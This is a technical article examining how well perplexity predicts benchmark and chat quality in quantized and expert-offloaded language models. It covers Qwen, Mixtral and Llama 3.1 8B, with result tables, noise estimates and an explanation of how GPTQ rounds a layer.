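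Perplexity can mislead when comparing models of different sizes. The 14B model with GPTQ at 3 bits has a higher perplexity than the uncompressed 7B model (13.94 against 11.76), yet it scored higher on MMLU (59.7% against 55.8%) and FollowBench (44% against 40%) while using less memory (10.8GB against 15.1GB). It did worse at translating English into Chinese. The 72B model with GPTQ at 3 bits also had a slightly higher perplexity than the 14B baseline but scored five points higher on MMLU. These models share a tokenizer, so differences in how they split text can't explain the results. For the same rise in perplexity, rounding the weights seems to lower knowledge scores less than using a smaller model does.

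### Instruction following in the 14B model

Perplexity appears to be a poor predictor of the damage to the 14B model. In Jin and colleagues' summary table, the model's hard satisfaction rate drops from 53.16% at 16 bits to 49.22% with 8-bit GPTQ and 47.53% with 8-bit SpQR, while perplexity rises only from 9.84 to 9.85.

However, the 53.16 is evidently a copying error, because all three FollowBench scores in that row match those of the 72B baseline to two decimal places. The paper's appendix gives the 14B baseline a rate of 47%, and Jiang and colleagues, who created FollowBench, had measured 47.3% for the same uncompressed model. Compared with the correct baseline, the 8-bit versions scored slightly higher.

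With that correction, the 14B series looks like this:

| Version of Qwen 14B | Perplexity | Average accuracy (%) | Hard satisfaction rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit baseline | 9.84 | 62.9 | 47 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 9.85 | 62.7 | 49 |
| SpQR, 8-bit | 9.85 | 62.9 | 48 |
| LLM.int8(), 8-bit | 9.86 | 62.7 | 48 |
| SpQR, 4-bit | 9.94 | 62.7 | 47 |
| SpQR, 3-bit | 10.20 | 61.4 | 48 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 10.29 | 61.5 | 49 |
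| SpQR, 2-bit | 11.00 | 59.8 | 48 |
| GPTQ, 3-bit | 13.94 | 58.3 | 44 |
| GPTQ, 2-bit | 192,872 | 16.8 | 1 |

The decline in accuracy closely tracks the rise in perplexity. The hard satisfaction rate stays between 47% and 49% until perplexity reaches 11, then drops to 44% with GPTQ at 3 bits and to almost nothing at 2 bits.

With SpQR, the 7B model scored higher on FollowBench at 2 bits than at 3, even though its perplexity was worse (13.77 against 12.40). Its hard satisfaction rate was 38% against 36%, and it completed 1.55 difficulty levels in a row against 1.30. These differences are too small for FollowBench to measure.

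### How much FollowBench scores move by chance

Two percentage points are about 16 of FollowBench's 820 instructions. If the instructions were independent, a rate of 47% would have a standard error of 1.7 points. They aren't quite independent, because they are 164 requests, each at five levels of difficulty, and a model that fails a request at one level is more likely to fail it at the next. If a model always passed or failed all five levels of a request together, the standard error would be 3.9 points, so the true figure is between 1.7 and 3.9.

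A comparison between two versions of the same model is less noisy. If compression changes the outcome on 15% of instructions, some for better and some for worse, the difference in scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so gaps of up to nearly 3 points can easily arise by chance.

The AI judge, which grades nearly half of the instructions, adds more uncertainty. Jiang and colleagues compared 100 of its verdicts with the majority view of three human experts and found 88% agreement, slightly higher than the agreement among the experts themselves. That is good for a judge of this kind, but a 12% disagreement rate would mean roughly 50 disputed verdicts in a full run. If the judge makes the same mistake on both versions' answers, it cancels out in the comparison, but compression changes the wording of many answers, so some mistakes will affect only one version.

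On FollowBench, Jiang and colleagues measured a hard satisfaction rate of 55.3% for the uncompressed 72B model, while Jin and colleagues measured 53.2%. Jin and colleagues' LLM.int8() version scored 56.0%, 2.8 points above their uncompressed baseline, and it's hard to see how rounding to 8 bits could have improved the model. They tested the differences on MMLU and most other benchmarks for statistical significance, but reported no such test for FollowBench.

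SpQR's two-point advantage at 2 bits is well within this noise, so it isn't evidence for or against perplexity as a predictor. The drops of three to four points with GPTQ at 3 bits, on the 7B and 14B models, are borderline, and only the collapse at 2 bits is clearly larger than the noise.

### Range restriction

A correlation depends on how closely two measures are related and on how much the cases differ. When all the cases are similar, noise makes up most of the variation and the correlation shrinks, which statisticians call range restriction. Conversely, one or two extreme cases can produce a high correlation on their own.

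The 14B series shows both effects. Among the seven quantized versions with a perplexity of 11.00 or less, the correlation between perplexity and the hard satisfaction rate is close to zero. Adding the 3-bit GPTQ model brings it to −0.87, and adding the ruined 2-bit GPTQ model as well takes it past −0.99. Perplexity still barely predicts how the first seven rank, so the final correlation would not help someone choosing among them. Those seven are the realistic choices, since nobody would deploy the 2-bit GPTQ model.

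Perplexity is still useful even when its range is narrow, as long as the other measure is precise enough. For the same seven versions, the correlation between perplexity and average accuracy is close to −1. That average covers about 38,500 questions, so it detects losses of one or two points that FollowBench would miss.

Noise may not fully explain the flat FollowBench scores. With GPTQ at 3 bits, the 72B model lost almost five points of average accuracy, but its hard satisfaction rate fell only from 53.2% to 52.7%. Rounding may harm a model's ability to follow instructions about format or style less than its ability to recall facts. The calibration text consisted of instructions and answers, which may also have helped protect instruction following. The result may not hold for other models, since Lee and colleagues found that quantized models with 1 to 405 billion weights often struggle to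 follow instructions.

Perplexity does not always track accuracy this closely. In Llama 3.1 8B at 3 bits, for instance, WikiText-2 perplexity can stay low while the written answers break down.

### Total bits in Llama 3 models

*Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) later compared a wider range of models, with 63 versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.2 models that have 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion weights. It arranged them by total bits, the number of weights multiplied by the bits per weight, which puts small models at high precision and large models at low precision on the same scale. For example, the newer Qwen3 8B at 16 bits and Qwen3 32B at 4 bits both take about 15.3GB.

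Perplexity on WikiText-2, C4 and PTB improved steadily as total bits increased, and so did accuracy on three sets of questions about trivia, conversations and common sense. For any given total, a larger model at 4 bits did better on both measures than a smaller one at 16 bits, but at 3 or 2 bits the larger model did worse. Perplexity and accuracy would therefore both have led someone with a fixed amount of memory to choose 4 bits.

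To explain this, Ayadi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each compressed model's next-token probabilities and its baseline's. At 4 bits the divergence was small at every model size they measured, so the benefit of more weights exceeded the rounding damage. At 2 bits it was too large for extra weights to offset. At 3 bits it shrank as models grew from 1 to 8 billion weights, which fits the larger 3-bit models' better results.

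The models differ several-hundredfold in total bits, which limits what this agreement can show, because almost any two measures of quality would improve together over such a range. The charts also include only the best quantization method at each number of bits, and the accuracies come from samples of 1,000 questions. The charts therefore don't show whether perplexity can identify the better of two 4-bit versions of one model. The study also doesn't show whether perplexity predicts how well a model follows written instructions, because the benchmarks it lists under "instruction following" are HellaSwag and ARC (a set of science questions), which are both multiple-choice tests.

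Ayadi and colleagues did find that one property, whether a model was more uncertain when its answer was wrong than when it was right, changed differently from both perplexity and accuracy. They measured uncertainty by how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. On trivia questions, uncertainty best separated wrong answers from right ones in medium-sized models at 4 bits. Among models at 4 bits or more, the largest had the best perplexity and accuracy, but their uncertainty was a poorer guide to which answers were wrong.

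## Mixtral with expert offloading

In December 2023, Eliseev and Mazur ran Mixtral 8x7B on graphics cards that could hold only part of it. They combined expert offloading with quantization, using different numbers of bits for the attention layers and the experts. Offloading affected only speed, so the changes in scores came from quantization. Quantizing the attention layers lowered MMLU scores more than perplexity would suggest.

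### Why a wrong guess costs only time

A 12GB card has room for two of the eight experts in each Mixtral layer. If the card holds a layer's experts 3 and 5 from earlier tokens and the gating function picks 3 and 7 for the next one, the program uses expert 3 immediately. It copies expert 7 from ordinary memory and removes expert 5, which has gone unused for longest. The layer then multiplies the same activations by the same weights as it would on a card that held all eight experts.

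Early loading guesses which experts the next layer will need by running that layer's gating function before its real activations arrive. The guess is often right because each layer adds to the activations it receives instead of recomputing them. When the real activations arrive, the program runs the gating function again and uses only this second result to choose the experts. If the program guessed expert 7 but the layer needs expert 2, the layer waits for the program to fetch expert 2 and does not use expert 7.

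On an RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card, Mixtral with 2-bit experts generated 0.92 tokens per second when the program copied every layer in full. Copying only the experts each token needed raised the speed to 1.55, adding the cache raised it to 2.05, and adding early loading raised it to 2.28. None of these three changes affects the model's next-token probabilities.

The cache still missed often. *In-depth Analysis on Caching and Pre-fetching in Mixture of Experts Offloading* (2025), which builds on the same code, reports that consecutive tokens use the same expert up to about 30% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance, so recent use only weakly predicts which expert will be needed next. According to *Fewer Expert Transfers Without Changing Routing* (2026), a cache that always dropped the expert whose next use was furthest away would need 2.1 times fewer copies, with the same output.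 A real program doesn't have that information in advance, so this is a limit to aim for.

### Scores at different bit widths

Eliseev and Mazur quantized the model with HQQ, so no calibration text could favour either perplexity test. These are the main results:

| Attention bits | Expert bits | Size (GB) | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 86.99 | 3.59 | 6.52 | 70.51 |
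| 16 | 4 | 25.82 | 3.67 | 6.58 | 70.30 |
| 16 | 3 | 23.21 | 3.96 | 6.78 | 69.32 |
| 16 | 2 | 19.33 | 4.52 | 7.31 | 66.66 |
| 4 | 4 | 23.99 | 3.76 | 6.66 | 69.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 21.37 | 4.05 | 6.87 | 68.47 |
| 4 | 2 | 17.54 | 4.61 | 7.42 | 65.58 |
| 3 | 4 | 23.92 | 4.06 | 6.97 | 66.54 |
| 3 | 3 | 21.31 | 4.34 | 7.21 | 65.79 |
| 2 | 4 | 23.79 | 5.08 | 8.06 | 59.00 |

Eliseev and Mazur reported all three scores for 13 versions. In 75 of the 78 possible pairs, the version with the lower WikiText-2 perplexity also had the higher MMLU score. In the other three pairs, the version with the higher MMLU score had 16-bit attention.

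Some of these exceptions could be due to chance. MMLU's standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, so two versions tested on separate sets of questions would have to differ by about 1.1 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. A smaller gap can be significant if both versions answer the same questions. If 10% of those answers changed between right and wrong from one version to the other, the threshold would be about 0.5 points.

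By this standard, rounding only the experts to 4 bits did not measurably lower the MMLU score (a loss of 0.2 points), but rounding them to 3 bits did (a loss of 1.2 points). The version with 16-bit attention and 2-bit experts ties on MMLU with the one with 3-bit attention and 4-bit experts. Their scores differ by 0.12 points, or about 17 questions, although the first version's perplexity is 11% higher on WikiText-2 and 5% higher on C4.

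The comparison with 3 bits throughout is less certain. That version has better perplexity than the one with 16-bit attention and 2-bit experts on both texts (4.34 against 4.52, and 7.21 against 7.31), but its MMLU score is 0.9 points lower. That gap would not be significant if the two versions had answered separate samples of questions. On the same questions, it would be significant unless more than about a quarter of them changed between right and wrong, so their order by perplexity is probably wrong. The remaining exception, 4 bits throughout against 16-bit attention with 3-bit experts, is a difference of 0.2 points and could easily be chance.

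### Attention bits and MMLU

In the version with 4 bits throughout, cutting the experts to 3 bits raises WikiText-2 perplexity from 3.76 to 4.05 and lowers the MMLU score by 0.6 points. Cutting the attention layers to 3 bits instead raises perplexity by almost the same amount, to 4.06, but lowers the MMLU score by 2.6 points. The two resulting versions are 1.9 points apart on MMLU, which is significant even by the stricter threshold of 1.1. Their C4 perplexities differ slightly, at 6.87 with 3-bit experts and 6.97 with 3-bit attention layers.

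Quantizing the attention layers further also saves little memory, because nearly all of Mixtral's weights are in its experts. Going from 4 bits to 3 saves 2.6GB in the experts but only 0.07GB in the attention layers. Two versions look equally good on WikiText-2, but one is larger and does worse on MMLU.

One possible explanation is that attention layers carry information between tokens, while experts process each token separately. To answer an MMLU question, the model has to look back at particular places in the prompt to follow the pattern of the solved examples, compare the four options and match the best one to its letter. But many words in a Wikipedia article can be predicted from the few words before them. Rounding the attention layers might therefore harm the model's choice of letter more than its prediction of an average word.

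Eliseev and Mazur did not test this hypothesis. One test would be to drop the lettered options and score the text of each answer, as HellaSwag does with its endings. If the gap between the two versions shrank, the letters would be part of the cause. The pattern also comes from only one model and one quantization method. Some later systems avoid the question by rounding only the experts. *Every Expert Counts* (2026), for example, describes a system that keeps every expert, stores them at 4 bits and caches some on the graphics card. On OLMoE, a small open mixture of experts, the system cut peak reserved graphics memory by 87% and kept 82% of the 16-bit model's speed.

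### Speed on one model, quality on another

Eliseev and Mazur wanted to run Mixtral as a chat assistant, so they measured speed on the chat version, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, with prompts from recorded conversations. They measured perplexity and MMLU on the base model, which has no chat training, because it suited the available benchmarks better. They measured quality only by scoring fixed text and reported no instruction-following score for either model, so the results give no direct evidence of how well the compressed assistant wrote.

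The speed tests used 4-bit attention with 3-bit or 2-bit experts. These settings lowered the base model's MMLU score by 2.0 and 4.9 points, respectively. Going from 3-bit to 2-bit experts therefore lowered the score by another 2.9 points, but made the model only 12% faster on the RTX 3060. Mixtral with 2-bit experts still scored 4.3 points higher than a 4-bit version of the much smaller Mistral 7B, which got 61.3%.

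Their "2-bit" experts took 2.6 bits per weight because of the small groups. This probably helped a good deal, since *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) gives an MMLU score of only 42.8% for Mixtral with all experts at an average of 2 bits.

### Offloading that changes the output

Better caching can only partly reduce the delay from loading experts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CECAR*, tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 128 experts per layer, on a card with room for 24 of them. Even if every future expert request had been known in advance, the cache would have held the right expert only 84% of the time. Loading the others from disk would have taken over three quarters of the time per token.

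Many later systems therefore do not preserve the model's exact output. When an expert isn't already loaded, they skip it, use a cached expert in its place or load a copy with fewer bits. This is lossy offloading, while the caching and early loading in Eliseev and Mazur's system are lossless. *MoE-CORE* (2026) describes a program that supports both. It normally waits for the right expert, but an optional setting lets it use a cached expert instead if their gating scores are close. This setting is off in the main speed tests.

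#### Favouring experts already in memory

The damage from replacing an expert depends on its rank by gating score. In *Mixture of Cache-Conditional Experts for Efficient Mobile Device Inference*, Skliar, van Rozendaal and colleagues (2024) swapped one of the chosen experts for a random one and measured WikiText perplexity. Replacing the top-ranked expert severely damaged all four models they tested, including Mixtral. Replacing the second-ranked expert noticeably damaged the models, but they still worked. In models with many small experts, replacing the third-ranked expert or a lower one made little difference.

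They used this tolerance to steer the gating function towards experts already in memory:

z′ = z + λ × Δ × m

Here z is an expert's original gating score, and m is 1 if the expert is in the cache and 0 otherwise. Δ is the average distance between the highest and lowest scores in the layer, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the program prefers cached experts. Suppose experts A, B and C have scores of 5.0, 4.1 and 3.5, only C is in the cache, and λ × Δ is 1. C's score rises to 4.5, so a layer that uses two experts picks A and C instead of A and B. The original scores still determine how much each chosen expert contributes to the result. The program can also protect the top-ranked experts by always loading them.

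This cut cache misses by more than half. Perplexity rose by 0.1% to 3%, while accuracy on MMLU and on GSM8K's math problems changed by less than 0.1%. On MMLU, that is at most about 14 questions, which is well within the noise. *SMoE* (2025) also reports negligible changes in accuracy when a system replaces only low-scoring experts.

The results differ for free generation. Kim and colleagues reproduced this routing method on Qwen3-30B-A3B and compared the model's output with its output under exact routing. The two texts diverged after 23 tokens on average, and only 6.8% of tokens matched overall. Matching tokens by position can exaggerate the difference, because one extra word shifts everything after it, but the model was clearly writing different text.

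Its benchmark scores moved much less:

| Routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B | HumanEval | MBPP | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 67.7 | 64.4 | 36.7 | 56.7 | 2.8 |
| Skliar and colleagues' method | 67.5 | 61.8 | 38.0 | 55.3 | 8.6 |
| CECAR | 67.9 | 61.1 | 36.4 | 56.4 | 12.5 |
| Skipping low-weight experts | 65.4 | 52.1 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 4.7 |

HumanEval and MBPP test programming, and MATH-500 tests mathematics. Each score is the average of three runs, which typically varied by one to three points. For the two methods that favour cached experts, only the drop of about three points on MBPP stands out from that variation. CECAR, Kim and colleagues' system, also predicts which cached experts the model will soon need again and drops low-ranked experts that are not in the cache.

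The method in the last row, which skips experts without checking whether they are in the cache, lost only 2 points on HumanEval but 19 on MATH-500. Someone testing on a single benchmark could easily have missed the damage. Kim and colleagues didn't report perplexity, so their results don't show whether it would have revealed the damage.

#### Missing and substituted experts

Missing experts can also affect MMLU and HellaSwag differently. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on hardware failures in data centres, tested DeepSeek V3 with some of its experts missing. With half of them gone, MMLU fell from 84.5% to 58.4% and HellaSwag from 86.8% to 74.1%. MMLU lost 44% of its margin above chance, and HellaSwag lost 21%. With a different method of choosing the failed experts, both scores fell by only about five points, so which experts are missing evidently matters as much as how many.

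Substituting experts can reduce accuracy more than a system's summary suggests. In *BuddyMoE*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced a missing expert with one that the gating function often selects alongside it. They tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of science questions. With 75% of the experts on the GPU, average accuracy fell from 73.5% to 69.5%, and the model ran 7% faster. Random replacements reduced accuracy to 55%.

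With 50% and 37.5% of the experts on the card, BuddyMoE scored 63.5% and 64.5%. Wang and colleagues left the exact model's accuracy blank for these two settings, but lossless offloading gives the same answers whatever the cache size, so the right comparison is still 73.5%. BuddyMoE lost 10 and 9 points and ran 6% and 10% faster. Losses this large are hard to reconcile with the "negligible accuracy loss" in the paper's abstract.

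#### Low-bit copies with repairs

Liu, Gagnon and colleagues (2025), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Adaptive Mixture-of-Experts via Low-Rank Compensation*, reported perplexity and MMLU for the same versions. They stored every expert at 2 bits, together with a small correction for its rounding error. The correction consists of two thin matrices whose product approximates the difference between the original and the rounded weights. For each token, the program loads corrections only for the experts with the highest gating scores and uses the others in their rough form. Liu and colleagues varied which of the chosen experts got a correction:

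| Model | Corrected experts, by gating score | WikiText-2 perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1st | 6.32 | 47.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2nd | 16.76 | 25.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1st and 2nd | 6.21 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 1st | 17.81 | 25.8 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 1st to 3rd | 10.99 | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 4th to 6th | 16.03 | 25.8 |

In Mixtral, the two measures agree. Correcting the top expert gives nearly all of the improvement, while correcting only the second expert leaves MMLU at chance level. This is consistent with the gating scores, which average 0.41 to 0.48 for Mixtral's top expert and 0.17 to 0.20 for the second.

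In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, correcting three experts instead of one cuts perplexity by 38%, from 17.81 to 10.99, but MMLU rises by only three points and stays close to chance. Much of this gap arises because a model that can barely choose the right letter scores about 25% on MMLU whether its perplexity is 16 or 18. Perplexity still shows differences between models this weak, but the improvement here is of little use to someone who needs correct answers.

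Even with both experts corrected, this Mixtral scored 17 points lower on MMLU than Eliseev and Mazur's version with 4-bit attention and 2-bit experts. Both teams used HQQ at a nominal 2 bits. Eliseev and Mazur quantized the weights in groups of 16, which may account for much of the gap.

#### Choosing the precision for each token

When compression does little damage, benchmark scores are less informative than perplexity. *Dynamic Expert Quantization for Scalable Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (2025) describes a system that gives more bits to frequently used experts. In its tests, a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model averaged 65.3 with 16 bits, 64.0 with 4 bits throughout and 64.4 with the new system. One of the five tests, the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, has only 30 problems. The 4-bit model solved six and the 16-bit model seven, and that one problem accounts for half the drop in the average.

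*PagedMoE* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) chooses the number of bits for each expert separately for every token. The program stores each expert as a series of layers of bits. The first two layers form a usable 2-bit expert, and each further layer refines it. For every token, the program gives more bits to the experts with high gating scores and to those most affected by rounding. If the cache already holds two layers of an expert and the token needs four, the program loads only the missing two.

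They applied this to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, quantizing only the experts. The average below covers five tests: GSM8K, the harder part of ARC, GPQA Diamond and two sets of common-sense and science questions.

| Version of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | WikiText-2 perplexity | Average of five tests (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit baseline | 3.171 | 69.3 | 54.5 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 3.201 | 68.3 | 53.0 |
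| PagedMoE, 4 bits for every expert | 3.223 | 68.5 | 51.0 |
| PagedMoE, 2.5 bits on average | 3.240 | 68.7 | 52.5 |

Among the three compressed versions, the benchmark average rises as perplexity gets worse, but the averages differ by less than half a point and the trend is almost certainly noise. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the widest gap in the last column is seven questions, and the standard error of each score is about 3.5 points.

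The perplexities differ by about 1%, but every version predicts the same long text, so small differences are easier to detect. Lin and colleagues therefore used perplexity to compare ways of distributing the bits. At an average of 2.5 bits, their method reached a perplexity of 3.240. The perplexity was 3.304 when the five experts with the highest gating scores got 4 bits and the other five got 1 bit, and 3.334 when the two groups got 3 and 2 bits.

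## Low WikiText perplexity and broken answers in Llama 3.1 8B at 3 bits

In April 2026, Kim and colleagues published a quantization method called DASH-Q and compared it with six others. At 3 bits, their GPTQ version of Llama 3.1 8B had a WikiText-2 perplexity of 8.33, better than AWQ's 8.90. But the GPTQ model did little better than guessing on multiple-choice tests, and nearly all its chat answers got the lowest grade. GPTQ may have fitted the model too closely to its calibration text, which came from the training part of WikiText-2. This doesn't explain all the results, and the run may have been faulty.

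### The 3-bit scores

Kim and colleagues ran every method themselves on the chat version of the model. Three of the methods build on GPTQ. QuIP and QuaRot first mix the channels of each layer, which spreads out the outliers, and OWQ keeps 128 sensitive channels at higher precision. The table lists the 3-bit versions in order of perplexity:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | WikiText-2 perplexity | Average of eight tests (%) | HellaSwag (%) | MT-Bench |
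|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit baseline | 7.22 | 67.76 | 79.54 | 7.54 |
| OWQ | 8.10 | 64.49 | 76.99 | 7.21 |
| QuaRot | 8.19 | 64.45 | 76.36 | 7.00 |
| QuIP | 8.24 | 64.71 | 76.23 | 6.84 |
| GPTQ | 8.33 | 40.43 | 37.55 | 0.97 |
| DASH-Q | 8.52 | 64.99 | 76.27 | 7.28 |
| AWQ | 8.90 | 63.15 | 75.27 | 6.89 |
| Round-to-nearest | 11.02 | 59.67 | 71.38 | 5.68 |

The eight tests, which include HellaSwag, cover common sense, science and reading. Random guessing would average about 35%. The baseline scored 32 points above that, the AWQ version 28 and the GPTQ version 5. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the GPTQ version got 39.8%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. About 62% of the correct answers are yes, so a model that nearly always answered no would score about this low.

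Perplexity looks like a reasonable guide for the methods other than GPTQ. Among them, round-to-nearest is worst on every measure, and AWQ is second worst on perplexity and average accuracy. GPTQ's perplexity is only 15% above the baseline's, which gives no reason to suspect a broken model. The DASH-Q version at 2 bits had a perplexity of 16.98, twice GPTQ's, but averaged 56.5% on the eight tests and 2.91 on MT-Bench.

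### An average grade below 1

MT-Bench grades run from 1 to 10, so the GPTQ version's average of 0.97 should be impossible. (The paper's text gives 0.98, but the category scores in its table average 0.97.) It scored 0.80 in mathematics, 0.95 in coding and in the humanities, 1.05 in roleplay and 1.00 in the other four categories. Each category has 20 grades, so six grades of 0, one of 2 and 153 of 1 would produce exactly these scores.

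Kim and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the AI judge and did not explain the scores below 1. The judge may have given a few answers a 0 even though the scale starts at 1, or the program may have entered 0 or −1 when it could not find a grade in the judge's reply. In either case, almost all the answers must have been very bad. Kim and colleagues described the score as "consistent with malformed or repetitive outputs" but printed none of the answers.

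### The 4-bit and 2-bit versions

GPTQ already did worst at 4 bits on everything except perplexity:

| 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B | WikiText-2 perplexity | Average of eight tests (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWQ | 7.42 | 66.98 | 7.38 |
| QuaRot | 7.45 | 66.70 | 7.53 |
| QuIP | 7.46 | 66.72 | 7.46 |
| GPTQ | 7.48 | 65.63 | 6.95 |
| AWQ | 7.53 | 67.07 | 7.46 |
| DASH-Q | 7.55 | 66.90 | 7.62 |
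| Round-to-nearest | 7.89 | 66.61 | 7.43 |

The methods rank very differently on perplexity and chat. OWQ has the best perplexity and the second-lowest chat score, while DASH-Q has the second-worst perplexity and the highest chat score. Kim and colleagues present this as a case where perplexity fails to predict chat quality. But six of the seven chat scores are within 0.24 of each other, and noise in MT-Bench could easily produce a spread that small.

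GPTQ's score is harder to dismiss because it is almost half a point below the next lowest. Most of the loss is in mathematics, where the grade fell from 6.55 to 4.70, and in coding, where it fell from 6.70 to 5.00. Neither drop is measured precisely, but the model's lower accuracy on the eight tests is consistent with both.

At 2 bits, most versions of Llama 3.1 8B scored about 1 on MT-Bench, whether their perplexity was 21 or 42,446. The two best versions, OWQ and DASH-Q, had similar perplexities of 15.80 and 16.98, but OWQ averaged 42.5% on the eight tests and DASH-Q averaged 56.5%. The results for Qwen3-14B were similar. QuaRot and DASH-Q had perplexities of 11.79 and 11.38, but QuaRot had an average accuracy of 53.9% and a chat score of 2.35, while DASH-Q had 64.4% and 6.12.

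Multiple-choice tests can also miss some of this damage. The 2-bit GPTQ version of Qwen3-14B still averaged 51.8% accuracy, well above chance, but scored only 1.29 on MT-Bench.

### How GPTQ rounds a layer

GPTQ compresses one layer at a time. With X for the recorded activations, it minimizes the squared difference between the layer's original output and its output after rounding:

error = ‖WX − ŴX‖²

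Each row w of the weight matrix contributes separately to this sum, and its share depends on the activations only through a matrix H:

error for one row = (w − ŵ) H (w − ŵ)ᵀ, where H = XXᵀ

H has one row and one column for each input channel. The diagonal entry for a channel is the sum of its squared activations, so a large entry means an error in that channel's weight has a large effect. The off-diagonal entry for two channels is the sum of the products of their activations. If it is large and positive, their activations tend to rise and fall together, and an error in one weight can cancel an opposite error in the other.

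GPTQ uses these possible cancellations. Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of LLM Quantization*, set out the procedure, which in outline is:

1. Run the calibration text through the model and compute H. Add a small constant to the diagonal, typically 1% of its average, so that the matrix has an inverse.
2. Choose the scales that determine the allowed values.
3. Round the first column of weights, which holds all the weights for the first input channel.
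4. Adjust the columns still to come so that they cancel as much of the resulting output error as possible.
5. Round the next column, starting from its adjusted weights, and continue to the last one. No column remains to absorb the last column's error.

If rounding changes weight j from wⱼ to ŵⱼ, step 4 changes each remaining weight i in the same row by:

change in wᵢ = (ŵⱼ − wⱼ) × [H⁻¹]ᵢⱼ / [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

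Here H⁻¹ is the inverse of the part of H that covers the columns not yet rounded. An older method chose the next weight to round separately in each row, picking the one that would add the least error. GPTQ rounds the columns in the same fixed order for every row, so all rows can use the same inverse, which makes the method fast enough for large models.

Suppose two channels always carry the same activation in the calibration text, their weights are 0.4 and 0.3, and the quantized weights must be whole numbers. When both activations are 1, the correct output is 0.7. Round-to-nearest sets both weights to 0 and outputs 0, an error of 0.7. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0 and adds the missing 0.4 to the second, which becomes 0.7 and rounds to 1. Its output is 1, an error of 0.3.

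Now suppose the model is given a different kind of text, in which only the second channel is active. The correct output is 0.3. Round-to-nearest still gives 0, an error of 0.3, but GPTQ gives 1, an error of 0.7. The correction helps only when the two channels behave as they did in the calibration text.

### Unstable entries in the matrix

Most layers of Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 input channels, so H has 4,096 diagonal entries and about 8.4 million distinct off-diagonal ones, one for each pair of channels. Kim and colleagues estimated all of them from 128 passages. They argue that the off-diagonal estimates are mostly noise and that GPTQ therefore corrects for relationships between channels that do not exist in other text.

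Their evidence comes from the tenth layer of an older model, Llama 2 7B. They computed H from between 8 and 2,048 passages and compared each estimate with a reference based on 4,096. The diagonal entries came close to the reference with few passages, while the off-diagonal ones stayed far from it even with much larger samples. They also drew 100 pairs of independent 128-passage samples and compared the matrices within each pair. To see where the differences came from, they multiplied the off-diagonal entries by a factor ρ between 0 and 1. Even a small ρ made the two matrices differ nearly as much as the full ones. They also divided each entry's average across samples by its standard deviation. This ratio was high for most diagonal entries and low for most off-diagonal ones.

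GPTQ's results also depended more on sample size than DASH-Q's did. On Llama 2 7B, GPTQ's perplexity rose above 100 with four passages or fewer, while DASH-Q's stayed between 8.22 and 8.36 with as few as two.

DASH-Q discards the off-diagonal entries. It minimizes the sum of Hⱼⱼ(wⱼ − ŵⱼ)², so it weights each rounding error by the size of that weight's own activations and doesn't adjust other weights to compensate. For each group, it alternates nine times between rounding the weights and recalculating the best-fitting scale and zero point. Because DASH-Q also chooses scales differently, its better benchmark scores don't show how much discarding the off-diagonal entries helped. Quantizing Llama 3.1 8B with GPTQ at several values of ρ would have been a more direct test, but Kim and colleagues report using ρ only to measure stability.

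### Noise alone would also raise perplexity

Random noise in H does not explain why WikiText-2 perplexity stayed low, because the test set contains different articles from the training set. If two channels happened to rise and fall together in 128 training passages, correcting for that coincidence should not help on the test articles, and perplexity should rise along with the other errors. Perplexity could stay low while the other scores collapse only if GPTQ relied on relationships that hold across Wikipedia articles but not in science questions or chats.

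The choice of calibration text can affect a quantized model's perplexity. In the 2023 AWQ paper, Lin and colleagues changed only the calibration text. They quantized OPT-6.7B to 3 bits after calibrating on either medical abstracts or company emails, then measured perplexity on both. A mismatch between calibration and test text raised perplexity by 2.3 to 4.9 with GPTQ and by 0.5 to 0.6 with AWQ, on perplexities of roughly 30 to 50. GPTQ was clearly more sensitive to the choice of text, but the effect was far smaller than the collapse in Llama 3.1 8B.

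The GPTQ version's HellaSwag score fell from 79.5% to 37.6%, which supports the idea that the damage was uneven. HellaSwag ranks possible endings to captions and how-to articles by perplexity per byte, so most endings would have kept their rank if the model had predicted this text almost as well as it predicted Wikipedia. It had probably become much worse at predicting it. C4 perplexity would have shown whether the model had also become much worse at predicting ordinary web pages, but Kim and colleagues report only WikiText-2 perplexity.

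The length of the text may matter as well. Benchmark questions are short, while perplexity tests usually use windows of 2,048 tokens, the length of the calibration passages here. A rise in perplexity from 7.22 to 8.33 adds 0.143 to the average negative log-probability per token, or about 293 over a whole window. If that increase were spread evenly over the first 50 tokens, each would be about 350 times less probable than before, and predictions for the remaining 1,998 would be unaffected. A model damaged in this way would fail on short questions but still have a perplexity of 8.33. Measuring perplexity on 100-token windows would be an easy way to check for this.

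Neither explanation accounts for the results of QuIP, QuaRot and OWQ. All three use the same kind of off-diagonal entries, and Kim and colleagues calibrated them on the same text, but at 3 bits they still scored about 64 to 65% on the eight tests and around 7 on MT-Bench. If fitting Wikipedia caused the collapse, spreading out or protecting the outliers must have prevented most of it in these three methods.

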